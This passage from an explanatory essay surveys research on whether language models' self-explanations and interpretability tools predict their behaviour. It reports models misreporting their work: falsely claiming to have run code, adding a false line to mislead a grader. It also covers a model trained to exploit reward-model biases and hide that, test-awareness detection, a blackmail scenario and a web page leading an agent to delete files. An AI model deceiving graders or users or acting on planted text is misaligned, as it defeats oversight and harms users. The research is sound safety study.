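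The explanations still left out a lot. A model sometimes gives different answers to the same question, so no predictor could reach an NSG of 100%. But a predictor that knew Qwen3-32B's most common answer to every case would have reached 77.8%, and the explanations reached 35.6%. For gemma-3-27b-it, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. These are averages, and NSG varied widely by subject, from 42.8% on diabetes cases to 6.0% on moral dilemmas.

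The explanation misled every predictor in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model. In one GPT-5.2 case, the model had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue straight, and explained that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, so that continuing straight would kill four women, the model chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this question.

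The men died both times, and the explanations never mentioned gender. Many people would accept the stated principle as a justification for the first choice, and nobody could have known from that choice alone that the model wouldn't apply that principle to the second.

The wider results don't support the idea that explanations mainly hide biases that would embarrass a developer, though this example could suggest it. In the income dataset, changing a person's education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, but changing their sex, race or age didn't. In the breast cancer data, the worst feature was whether the patient had received radiation therapy. Mayne and colleagues conclude that most failures come from the difficulty of putting technical judgements into words. However, the models they tested had no obvious incentive to mislead, and explanations might be worse from models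 that do.

### What people learn from the explanations

Most of these experiments used language models as the readers. In their January study, Hong and Roth also tested 28 people, who predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence | 3.21 | 4.38 |

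Accuracy rose by about 14 correct predictions out of 700, which could well be chance, while confidence rose much more. A person who reads a plausible explanation may therefore feel that they understand a model without being noticeably better at predicting what it will do.

The participants' written comments show how this can happen. One explanation of an answer about mail carriers compared them with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as a case where a persuasive detail replaced a correct guess with a wrong one. Explanations helped more when they stated a rule that applied directly to the follow-up question. For example, one participant read that free school lunches go to eligible students and worked out how the model would answer when asked whether students are guaranteed a lunch.

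The study is small, and GPT-4 is an old model. The study also casts doubt on using language models in place of human readers. On the questions that people answered, the language-model judge agreed with their yes-or-no predictions about 60% of the time, while random guessing would give 50% agreement. A high NSG among language models is therefore weak evidence that an explanation would help the refused loan applicant.

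Explanations may also be less helpful to more capable readers. The stronger judge in the January study gained about half as much from them as the weaker one, largely because it predicted better without them. Mayne and colleagues note that their five predictors weren't the best available, and that more capable ones might either benefit more from explanations or need them less.

### Training models to mention what influenced them

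Hase and Potts tried to make a model's reasoning more truthful by rewarding reasoning that helps a reader predict the model. They run the model with and without a hint, then give its reasoning to a second model, which predicts what the first model answers without the hint. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state the hint's influence. They then train it toward versions that lead to correct predictions and away from misleading ones. This discourages the model from omitting a hint's influence, but not from following the hint.

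They score the result by combining the two rates that matter in a hint test:

score = √(share of influential hints detected × share of harmless hints correctly dismissed)

This scoring gives no credit to a reader who always says that the hint made no difference. If hints change 35% of answers, that reader is right 65% of the time but scores zero. Training raised gpt-oss-120b's score by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. On the questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of influential hints that the reader detected rose from 12% to 87%. False alarms stayed below 3%, so the model hadn't simply learned to mention every hint. In the doughnut case, the trained model first argued for "yes" in its reasoning and then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

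Telling Qwen3-235B how the test worked made its reasoning noticeably more informative, but training beat the best instruction by 25 points. Giving gpt-oss-120b more time to reason made almost no difference.

The improvement carried over to new hints that favoured an answer, but hardly to hints against one, such as a fake comment in the question that marks an option as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, the score rose from 34% to 72% on hints for an answer and from 53% to 57% on hints against one. Hase and Potts also trained models on ordinary variations of a question, without hints. The reader's accuracy then rose by only about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets the rise came from more consistent answers, not better reasoning. A model that has learned to report hints may therefore be no better at explaining its answers to questions without them.

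### Training on measured outcomes

Karvonen and colleagues trained models to answer questions about behaviour the researchers hadn't planted, using experiments that CHIVE had already run. One question, based on Gemma's mistake about the range of a random number, is whether Gemma's description would change if the parameters had neutral names. The model sees its earlier response and answers yes or no, and the answer is correct if it matches the measured result of the edit.

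This training generalized well. Both trained models, Qwen3-8B and the larger Qwen3.5-397B, got better at predicting the effects of edits in new investigations, including ones that used a different source of prompts. They also got better at predicting whether removing a hint would change their answer, although the training hadn't targeted hints. The larger model had investigated itself, so its improvement can't have come from copying a stronger model's knowledge. But the trained models only reached about the level of Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts without any special training.

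The researchers also trained the models to write full explanations of their behaviour, using the reports from the same investigations. When asked why they had chosen an answer, only the larger model became noticeably better at crediting a hint that had influenced its choice. Its score rose from 0.59 to 0.68, where guessing would score about 0.5. The explanations helped two relatively weak readers, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B, predict the effects of edits, but made the predictions of two stronger readers, Qwen3.6-27B and Claude Opus 4.8, less accurate.

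One likely cause is that many of the reports, unlike the yes-or-no labels, are probably partly wrong. A strong reader can infer a lot from the transcript alone, so a partly wrong explanation may replace a better guess the reader would have made without it. The same explanation can therefore have a positive NSG with one reader and a negative one with another.

Labels also go out of date, because training a model to explain itself changes how it behaves. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) studied whether the model's explanations then match the old labels or its new behaviour. Suppose Qwen3-8B originally answers A with a hint and B without it, so the label records that removing the hint changes the answer from A to B. After training, the model answers B either way. If it has only learned to imitate the labels, it will still report a change, but if its explanations follow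 its behaviour, it will report that the answer stays at B.

After training changed the model's behaviour, its explanations mostly changed to match. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the trained model's explanation fitted the new behaviour 79% of the time on exam questions with hints, 82% on moral judgements of people's stories, and 63% on requests that the model might refuse depending on who was asking. These results depended on the training also penalising the model for drifting far from its original answers. Without that penalty, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

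Guo and colleagues then trained a model to explain its answers to real questions, while also training it on answers to nonsense questions without explanations. The model correctly described the effect of hints on the nonsense questions 90.5% of the time. The researchers also copied internal states from one run into another. Changes that shifted the answer usually shifted the explanation too, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 without the penalty. This suggests that the trained model uses much the same internal states to answer and to explain. The result is narrow because each model was trained on a single kind of question and tested mostly on the same kind.

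*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* describes another approach, which gives the model a separate role called the observer. The observer shares the assistant's weights but is trained only to answer questions about the assistant accurately. In one example, Qwen3.6-27B falsely claimed to have run some code and repeated the claim when a user asked about it, but the observer correctly reported that the code hadn't been run. Across tests for flattery, lies, cheating on coding tasks and similar behaviour, the observer's average AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.776 for asking the assistant directly and 0.828 for a more capable outside model that read the transcript. Training the assistant itself to answer the same questions in the first person gave 0.877, so most of the observer's gain over direct questions comes from the training, and a smaller part comes from the separate role.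 Some of these tests are small, and the one on cheating has only 40 cases.

### Does a model know something about itself that outsiders can't learn?

A model's explanation could help a reader for two reasons. The model may have information about its own processing that nobody else can get from its inputs and outputs, which researchers call privileged access. Or it may explain itself as a well-informed outsider would, from a general sense of what such models do. Researchers test for privileged access by comparing how well a model explains or predicts its own behaviour with how well another model explains or predicts it.

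In the main experiments of *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), a model predicted its own output for a given input more accurately than another model could. This advantage disappeared when models had to predict whether a hint would influence their answer. Li, Guo and colleagues, however, found a self-prediction advantage with hints in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025). Karvonen and colleagues then ran a similar comparison on CHIVE's data with the two models Li and colleagues had used, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. After training on Qwen's behaviour, Llama predicted Qwen as well as Qwen predicted itself, and the reverse was also true. Karvonen and colleagues say they don't know why their result differs from Li and colleagues'.

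| Study | What the model had to provide | What the outsider had to go on | Advantage for the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues | an explanation in its own words | the same question, and the same answer to it | 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG |
| *Introspective Oversight* | whether a behaviour had occurred | the same training data | AUROC of 0.907 against 0.684 and 0.647 |
| Li and colleagues | its answer without the hint | training on the model's behaviour | yes |
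| Binder and colleagues, hint test | whether a hint would matter | training on the model's behaviour | none |
| Karvonen and colleagues | whether an edit would matter | training on the model's behaviour | none |

The outsiders in the first study had a much harder task than those in the last three, because they had never studied the behaviour of the model they were compared with. Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The advantage of a model's own explanations over these replacements shows that explanations reflect real differences between models, but an outsider who had seen thousands of the model's answers might explain them just as well. The advantage is also small. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations had an NSG of 35.9% and the replacements 31.7%, so the replacements provided nearly nine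 tenths of the benefit.

Mayne and colleagues also mention that a model might have learned facts about itself during training, without being able to inspect its own reasoning. Access to its own chain of thought could explain part of the advantage too, although the Gemma 3 models, which don't write one, still had an advantage of 1.7 points.

The gap in the study of the observer is much larger, and its outside models had the same training data. But they scored 0.684 and 0.647, while an outside model that only read the transcripts, without that training, scored 0.828. Something other than a lack of access must have held the trained outside models back. Perhaps they were worse at this sort of judgement or learned less from the data. The comparison supports privileged access, but the gap probably exaggerates how much that access helps.

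None of this explains why Li and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues got opposite results from the same pair of models, but the form of the question might. As Hase and Potts describe Li and colleagues' experiment, the model had to predict its output for the question without the hint. The obvious way to do that is to work out its own answer while disregarding the hint. The model's weights determine that answer, while an outsider has to guess it. In the other two studies, the model only had to say whether something would change. An outsider can often get this right by learning which kinds of hint or edit tend to matter, so knowing the model's own answer helps less.

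The behaviour also differs: with a hint, the model chooses one of a few options, while CHIVE's questions are about whether an edit would change how often an oddity appears across many long responses. A model can't work this out by answering once internally, so sharing weights with the system may not help it much.

This account fits the pattern of results, including the advantage Binder and colleagues found in predicting specific outputs and their null result with hints. It remains a guess until someone asks the same pair of models both kinds of question about the same cases, and gives the outside model equal training. If it is right, models have an advantage mainly on questions that anyone who can run them could settle by removing the hint and checking the answer. Their self-reports would then be most useful where nobody can make the relevant edit, as with the model that bypassed a permission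 check, but researchers have the fewest measured outcomes for training in those cases.

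## Does looking inside a model improve predictions?

When nobody can rerun a model under altered conditions, people could examine its internal steps instead of asking it to explain itself. Defenders of the mechanism view have good reason to expect this to improve predictions. Anyone who has read the bank's rule can predict how the bank will treat a new kind of applicant, and a true account of a neural network's internal steps should likewise help people predict its behaviour in new cases. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that people can act on an interpretation of a model only if it specifies what should happen under counterfactual conditions.

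A mechanistic account can be true without improving anyone's predictions. For example, if the cause of a chatbot's mistake is already obvious from the conversation, an accurate reading of its internal states does not make its behaviour easier to predict.

### Predicting a neuron's activity

Early work of this kind tried to predict what happens inside a model rather than what it outputs. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) studied single neurons, the simple units that make up a network. They showed GPT-4 some text along with how strongly a neuron in the older model GPT-2 had responded to each part of it, and GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responded to. A language model then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activity on each part of a text. This method, called simulation scoring, scores an explanation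 by how well the predictions correlate with the real activity.

OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Just over 1,000 of the explanations scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly.

A high score can also be misleading. Suppose a neuron responds to "stop" only in the phrase "don't stop". The explanation "responds to the word 'stop'" is too broad, but EleutherAI, a research group, points out that a simulator could mark "stop" in every context and still get a high correlation.

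Even a perfect score would give little information about the model's output. In an example from OpenAI, a neuron that responds to full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help count sentences. The explanation "responds to full stops" predicts the neuron's activity equally well in both cases. Distinguishing between them requires finding out how the neuron affects the rest of the network. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) later added a score based on changing an internal feature and observing the effects. OpenAI also warned that its high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they only describe a correlation.

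### Three tools for reading activations

Newer tools are meant to describe a model's activations, the numbers its layers produce. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks each layer's activations down into a few active features from a large learned dictionary, each with a short label. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as whether they represent the prompt as a likely test.

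A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other reconstructs the activation from the description alone. Training minimises the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² between the original activation h and the reconstruction ĥ. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built NLAs whose reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. The training does not directly reward true descriptions. The researchers found that the descriptions often contained made-up details about the text the model was processing, though the general themes were more reliable, as were claims that recurred at several neighbouring points in the text.

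### Predicting the effects of edits with and without the tools

Karvonen and colleagues used their CHIVE experiments to test whether these tools help predict a model's behaviour. A language model acting as the predictor reads a conversation and one of CHIVE's claims about the effect of an edit, then gives a probability that the claim is true. For example, it might judge whether renaming "max" and "min" would affect Gemma's mistake about the range of a random number.

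One predictor sees only the conversation and the claim. Each of the others can also use one tool up to five times. Each use of the SAE or the NLA covers up to 32 positions in the text, while each use of the oracle answers one question about a chosen passage. These predictors can read the activations but can't change them or the prompt, because that would amount to running the experiment instead of predicting its result.

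These are the AUROCs (0.5 is guessing) for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B:

| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Conversation and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Conversation and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Conversation and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two of them made Gemini's much worse. The researchers also varied how many times Opus could use the tools and how much text each use covered. The difference from the conversation-only score ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. To include zero, the interval around −0.012 must extend at least 0.012 above it, so the test could have missed a gain of about 0.01, but probably not a large one.

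The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, both when it answered directly and when it wrote out its reasoning first. It also held for Gemma when the researchers dropped the filters they had used to select clear cases, leaving 4,433 claims. They had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve each tool's instructions and settings, without success.

The conversation-only predictor may already have been doing about as well as possible. Karvonen and colleagues say they don't know the highest achievable score, because some edits may have effects that nobody can predict without trying them. But the tools also failed on a harder set of 933 claims about Qwen's reasoning, chosen because the conversation-only predictor had been unsure of them.

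### What the readings left out

The predictors made some use of the tools. In the random-number case, Karvonen and colleagues report that an NLA description included the phrase "likely generating a random integer between min and max". This helped the predictor conclude that the parameter names had caused the error.

In another case, a user asked what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch. Gemma looked up the goals of a channel called "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that default stopped the behaviour. A predictor that saw only the conversation gave a 56% chance that the change would matter. Adding the NLA's descriptions lowered the estimate to 32%, because they were about famous streamers. The channel's owner is one, but the descriptions didn't indicate why Gemma had used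 the name.

The NLA changed Opus's yes-or-no answer on 16% of the claims where the edit mattered and 10% of those where it didn't, mostly to "no effect". Opus's accuracy therefore fell from 73% to 63% on the first group and rose from 74% to 81% on the second, so the loss and the gain roughly cancelled out.

Karvonen and colleagues conclude that the tools usually identify the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them. They had a language model search the NLA descriptions for explicit statements that one caused the other, then checked the flagged statements by hand. The search found such statements for only 3 of 479 claims where the edit mattered. Including the descriptions for every position in the conversation, not only the positions the predictor had chosen, raised the rate to only 1.2%.

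Weaker hints appeared for 47% of the claims where the edit mattered and 30% of those where it didn't, so they carried some information. But adding them to the conversation-only predictions raised the AUROC by only 0.001, which suggests the predictor could already get nearly all of that information from the conversation.

This gives defenders of the mechanism view a good reply. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation to go from cause to effect without gaps, and a list of what a model represents at different points doesn't do that. CHIVE tested readings of activations, not accounts of how one internal state leads to another. It also excluded experiments that replace an internal state, which are the usual way to test such accounts. Karvonen and colleagues themselves suggest that predicting the effects of edits may require access to a model's weights or circuits, though better tools for reading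 activations might also be enough. Defenders can keep the mechanism view on these grounds, but the reply doesn't help an auditor who has only readings of activations.

### Models with planted secrets

Karvonen and colleagues chose the three tools because they had worked in auditing exercises, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden goal, habit or secret and an auditor tries to discover it. A tool is useful if auditors succeed more often with it.

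Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit errors in a reward model, the system that scores a language model's answers during training. Its training texts described an invented Oxford study of 52 biases that reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them and conceal why. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the model and, in some versions, search its training data or use an NLA or an SAE. To succeed, the auditor had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting these biases. Noticing that it kept adding chocolate to recipes was not enough.

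Auditors with an NLA sometimes succeeded without access to the training data. They typically got the model to display one of its habits, then found NLA descriptions that mentioned known biases of reward models. A summary on Noqta's website gives success rates of 12% to 15% with NLAs, against less than 3% for the baselines. If these second-hand figures are right, NLAs make success several times more likely, but auditors still fail in most attempts.

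The exercise doesn't support all three tools equally. SAEs didn't reliably improve the auditor's success rate in any version of the exercise. In earlier work that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite, auditors succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the invented study, but failed with one trained without those texts. The NLA had an advantage because it started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the study. But NLAs didn't help when the auditor could search only the early training data, where a simple search quickly found the study.

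The difference from CHIVE probably comes from where the useful information was. When a user asks for an omelette recipe and gets one with chocolate, nothing in the conversation mentions reward models, so a reading that mentions them is new evidence. In another exercise, a model had to keep a word secret, and a good strategy was to search its activations for concepts that appeared nowhere in the conversation. This strategy wouldn't have helped with Gemma's mistake, because the names "max" and "min" were already in the prompt. The predictor needed to know whether they had caused the error.

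Auditing exercises therefore show that a tool can reveal knowledge that doesn't come out in conversation with a model. They are weaker evidence that the tool will find secrets nobody planted, because training a model to have a secret can leave unusually clear traces. Karvonen and colleagues also note that results can vary a lot with how the researchers trained the model.

### Claims about what a model believed

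Anthropic uses these tools in its system cards, the safety assessments it publishes for its models. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this use differs from their test. CHIVE mostly finds simple behaviour, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in short stories. System cards may discuss more sophisticated behaviour, such as a model writing code to fool a grader, which might have clearer internal representations. Auditors also often want to know what a model believed rather than which edit would have changed its behaviour.

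Karvonen and colleagues reply that claims about beliefs often imply a counterfactual, as with the model that bypassed a permission check. The same applies to a case from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview. The model was told not to use macros in a script, but it used one and added a line declaring that it had used none. NLA descriptions suggested that the model was thinking about a grader and saw the line as a way to mislead the grader. If this explains the line, the model should usually leave it out when it believes nobody will grade the script. If it would add the line anyway, the descriptions may be right that it was thinking about a grader, but they don't explain the behaviour.

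Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested an implied counterfactual of this kind in a simpler setting. When asked for a random odd number, Claude Opus 4.6 always gave one. When its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, it almost always gave an even number, without mentioning the reward. NLA descriptions indicated that the model represented even numbers as earning a reward. The researchers edited these descriptions to say that even numbers earned a penalty, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind. This is fairly good evidence that its representation of the reward affected its answer, though the researchers say its behaviour on this prompt was fragile.

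They also studied whether NLAs can detect when a model suspects it is being tested. They took descriptions from 50 random positions in the model's responses in each conversation and flagged the conversation if any description referred to a test. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing tests. They flagged more than 5% of the conversations in 10 of 16 sets of test conversations, and in 7 of those 10 sets the model's own output never mentioned a test. Rewriting test questions to look more realistic lowered the share of conversations flagged or left it unchanged, although some of the differences were small enough to be chance.

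These results suggest that the readings track suspicion, but they don't show that suspicion changed what the model did. In one test, Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down and declined, while NLA descriptions suggested that it found the scenario artificial. A safety team would want to know whether the model would also decline if it thought the engineer was real, but couldn't tell from the reading alone.

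A claim about what a model believed can matter even if the belief didn't affect what the model did. If a model knew that its code concealed misbehaviour, that is a reason to investigate it further, even if it would have written the same code without knowing. Karvonen and colleagues accept this, but warn that researchers often take readings of a model's beliefs after it has acted. In one case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rigged a calculation tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, and references to deception appeared only as it gave the answer. The researchers therefore concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone.

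An auditor might also use the tools to find an explanation to test. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. NLA descriptions suggested it had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. This led the researchers to look for and find faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

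Karvonen and colleagues doubt that the NLA was necessary for this discovery. They described this behaviour and three others from the same study to two older Claude models and asked each for its five best guesses at the cause, ten times per behaviour. For every behaviour, at least 60% of the attempts included the published cause among the first three guesses. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have made guessing easier. An auditor would also still have to find out which guess was right, but the tools gave no benefit on that task in CHIVE.

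System cards rarely compare a tool's readings with what someone could infer from the conversation alone, so readers usually can't tell how much the tool added. Karvonen and colleagues still value the tools as evidence about internal states, but they recommend treating causal claims based on the tools' readings as only suggestive.

### Predicting how models handle unfamiliar inputs

Looking inside should help most when models behave identically on every input anyone has tried. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, created this situation by training 270 small networks to classify strings of brackets. Acceptable training strings, such as "(())", had as many opening as closing brackets, and every closing bracket matched an earlier opening one. Every unacceptable string broke both rules. A network could therefore classify every training string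 correctly by only counting brackets, or by also checking their nesting.

These rules give different answers for the string "())(". It has two brackets of each kind, so the counting rule accepts it, but its third bracket closes nothing, so the nesting rule rejects it. All the networks were at least 99% accurate on strings like those in training, but they differed greatly from one another in how they treated strings like this one.

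The researchers tried to predict which rule each network would follow, using only its activity on familiar strings. They looked at its attention heads, which determine which input positions the network draws information from. Some heads consistently distinguished positions where too many brackets had closed. The researchers expected networks with such a head to follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed it, but the method missed about a third of the networks that followed this rule.

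They then compared this method with predictions from the networks' training settings, such as the number of layers. These are the AUROCs for networks the predictors hadn't seen:

| Basis for the prediction | New networks with familiar settings | New networks with unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of such a head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
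| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Knowing how a network had been built predicted its behaviour better than looking inside it when the settings were familiar. That knowledge was almost useless for unfamiliar settings, where the internal evidence still helped. This is a success for looking inside, because the networks' answers on familiar strings couldn't have distinguished the rules. It also fits the theorems of Bellot and colleagues, which limit what an observer can infer from behaviour alone but not what internal evidence might add.

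The method also worked on 79 larger networks that turned statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a network has to move "does" to the front, but one that has only learned to move the first auxiliary verb will move "doesn't". Whether a network had a head that attended to the main verb's auxiliary in familiar sentences predicted whether it followed the correct rule, with an AUROC of 0.76.

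These tasks are artificial, and the researchers could check their method on dozens of similar networks whose behaviour on unfamiliar inputs they already knew. Nobody has hundreds of versions of a large commercial model to compare. But Li and colleagues also cite successes with language models. Huang and colleagues (2025) found that internal features that affected a model's output on familiar inputs predicted its errors on unfamiliar ones better than features that didn't. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied a model's attention patterns, used them to predict a specific way to make it fail, and confirmed the prediction.

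In the bracket networks, a head's presence could predict that the network would follow the nesting rule even when the head didn't help it do so. The researchers forced every head to attend equally to all earlier positions. Networks whose heads had focused on the misplaced brackets in unfamiliar strings then followed the rule less. Networks whose heads had focused on the other brackets followed it more, so those heads had apparently hindered nesting, even though their presence also predicted it. This reversal appeared only when the researchers classified heads by their activity on unfamiliar strings. When they used familiar strings, as they had for their predictions, the intervention tended to reduce nesting for both types of head.

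In the networks that formed questions, disabling the heads that predicted the correct rule changed accuracy on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point on average.

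## Does a successful prediction show that an explanation is true?

The attention heads in those networks predicted a rule that they did little to produce. Similarly, a storm often follows a fall in a barometer's reading, but the barometer doesn't cause the storm. Falling air pressure lowers the reading and also helps cause the storm.

Still, a successful prediction must be some evidence for an explanation, because an explanation that predicts nothing is hard to distinguish from a story made up afterwards. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about how strong that evidence is.

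### One form for explaining and predicting

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *The Logic of Explanation*, proposed that people explain an event and predict it with the same kind of argument. The premises are facts about the circumstances, C₁ to Cₖ, and general laws, L₁ to Lᵣ. The conclusion E describes the event and must follow logically from the premises:

C₁, …, Cₖ, L₁, …, Lᵣ, therefore E

In one of their examples, someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, and the column dips briefly before it rises. The heat reaches the glass first, so the glass expands and leaves more room for the mercury. Then the mercury warms and expands more than the glass did. Anyone who knew these facts and laws in advance could have predicted the dip. We are explaining if we already know the event happened and look for the facts and laws it follows from, and predicting if we start from those facts and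 laws.

An explanation is incomplete if it could not have served as a prediction. "A tyre burst at high speed" doesn't fully explain why a car overturned, because nobody could have predicted the accident from that alone. Hempel and Oppenheim also warned against explaining an action by a motive that somebody thought of only afterwards. They accepted such an explanation only if people could test for the motive and general laws connected it with the action. The warning applies equally to a language model's account of an answer it has already given.

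They did not claim that a successful prediction proves an explanation. They required the premises to be true, and false premises can have true consequences. Someone who believes that whales are fish and that all fish live in water will correctly predict that the next whale lives in water.

### Hempel's defence

Seventeen years later, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel split the thesis into two claims. He defended the first, that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction. He left open the converse, that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation.

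His defence starts from the claim that a good answer to a "why" question must give information showing that the event was to be expected, at least with reasonable probability. Otherwise, he argues, nobody would have grounds for saying "That explains it".

One of his examples is the explanation of the barometer itself. Pumps in the seventeenth century could not raise water more than about 34 feet. Evangelista Torricelli suggested that air has weight and pushes the water up the pipe until the column of water balances it. Mercury is about 14 times as heavy as water, so the air should support a column of mercury about 2.4 feet high (34/14). Torricelli found that it did. A few years later, Blaise Pascal's brother-in-law carried a mercury barometer up a mountain, where there is less air above, and the column got shorter as he climbed.

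These results are impressive because someone without Torricelli's explanation had no reason to expect them. The less likely a prediction is to succeed if an explanation is false, the more its success supports that explanation. Suppose a prediction has a 90% chance of success if the explanation is true. If it has a 5% chance otherwise, success multiplies the odds in favour of the explanation by 0.90/0.05 = 18. If it has an 85% chance otherwise, success multiplies them by only about 1.06. Judging how strongly a success supports an explanation therefore requires knowing how often the prediction would have come true anyway.

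### Syphilis and paresis

The philosopher Michael Scriven objected that some good explanations could not have served as predictions. Only syphilis causes paresis, a disease of the brain. A doctor can apparently explain a patient's paresis by learning that the patient once had untreated syphilis. But few people with syphilis develop paresis, so the doctor should have predicted that this patient would not.

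Hempel replied that syphilis alone doesn't explain the paresis. A man can't win the Irish sweepstakes without a ticket, but buying one doesn't explain why he won. The explanation must be missing something, and Hempel used a similar case to show what that might be. Strong ultraviolet radiation causes skin cancer in only some people. When a person gets cancer after heavy exposure, doctors can infer that he was sensitive to radiation. His exposure and sensitivity together explain the cancer, and doctors could have used them to predict it if they had been able to test for sensitivity beforehand.

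Hempel called an explanation self-evidencing when the event it explains is an essential part of the evidence for it. He denied that this makes the explanation circular, because it takes for granted that the event happened and doesn't try to prove it. He accepted that such an explanation may rest on weak evidence.

This reply preserves the claim about explanations, but it implies that the doctor's ordinary explanation is incomplete until somebody discovers why this patient was susceptible. It also leaves out a prediction that the doctor can make. Suppose that 5 out of 100 people with untreated syphilis develop paresis. The best forecast for each of them is still "no paresis". But a doctor who believes that syphilis causes paresis can predict that treating all 100 early will prevent about five cases, and a trial could check this. It is less clear whether that is enough for an explanation, because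 the lottery ticket passes the same test. The man could not have won without it.

Rare AI failures can have this structure. If a certain sentence on a web page leads an agent to delete files in one run out of 1,000, the right forecast for any single run is still that the agent will not delete them.

### Shadows, pills and measles

The claim that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation has fared worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* gives the standard counterexample of a flagpole. If the pole has height h and the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon, the length of the shadow is

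s = h / tan θ

With the sun at 45°, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow. The height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the laws of light explain the length of the shadow. The same laws also let anyone calculate the pole's height h from the shadow's length s and the sun's angle θ, as h = s × tan θ. This calculation meets all the conditions Hempel and Oppenheim set for an explanation, yet nobody would say that the pole is 10 metres high because of its shadow.

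Prediction can also succeed with irrelevant premises. In an example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, a man regularly takes birth control pills. No man who takes them becomes pregnant, so we can predict with certainty that he won't, but the pills aren't the reason. Salmon concluded that an explanation has to cite causes. Hempel couldn't simply add that requirement, because he wanted to analyse causation in terms of regular patterns, and the pattern that connects the pole with its shadow holds in both directions.

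Hempel discussed Koplik spots, small white spots inside the cheeks that appear shortly before the other symptoms of measles. The spots are a good basis for predicting a fever, but they don't explain it. He argued that the pattern may not be a genuine law, since a doctor who put a little of the virus into someone's cheek might produce the spots without the disease. In effect, he separated the symptom from the cause by imagining an intervention.

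### Making the barometer fall

The same approach works for the barometer. Suppose the reading falls on one day in five, and storms follow 80% of those days and 10% of the others. Storms then follow 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24% of all days. Now suppose someone seals the barometer in a jar and, on randomly chosen days, pumps out some of the air, which makes the reading fall.

| Situation | Days on which a storm follows |
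|---|---|
| The reading falls by itself | 80% |
| The reading doesn't fall | 10% |
| Someone makes the reading fall | 24% |

Statisticians write the first figure as P(storm | reading falls) = 0.80 and the last as P(storm | do(reading falls)) = 0.24, where "do" means that someone caused the fall. Someone who believed that barometers cause storms would have predicted 80% in both cases. If air pressure causes both the reading and the storms, pumping out the jar should not affect the weather, so the result should be the ordinary rate of 24%. Jamming the needle also tests this explanation. The reading then stays the same when the air pressure falls, but storms come as often as before.

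Meteorologists can't lower the air pressure over a whole region to check its effect directly, so they rely on physical laws tested on a smaller scale. The effect of the flagpole's height on its shadow is easier to test. When the sun is at 45°, sawing 2 metres off the pole shortens the shadow by 2 metres. Shining a lamp on the last 2 metres of the shadow also shortens it, but the pole stays the same height.

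Interventions, such as counterfactual inputs, preserve part of the link between explanation and prediction. Someone who predicts what will happen without interference may be relying on a mere symptom, but someone who can also predict the results of interventions has learned something about causes.

### Predictors that solve the task themselves

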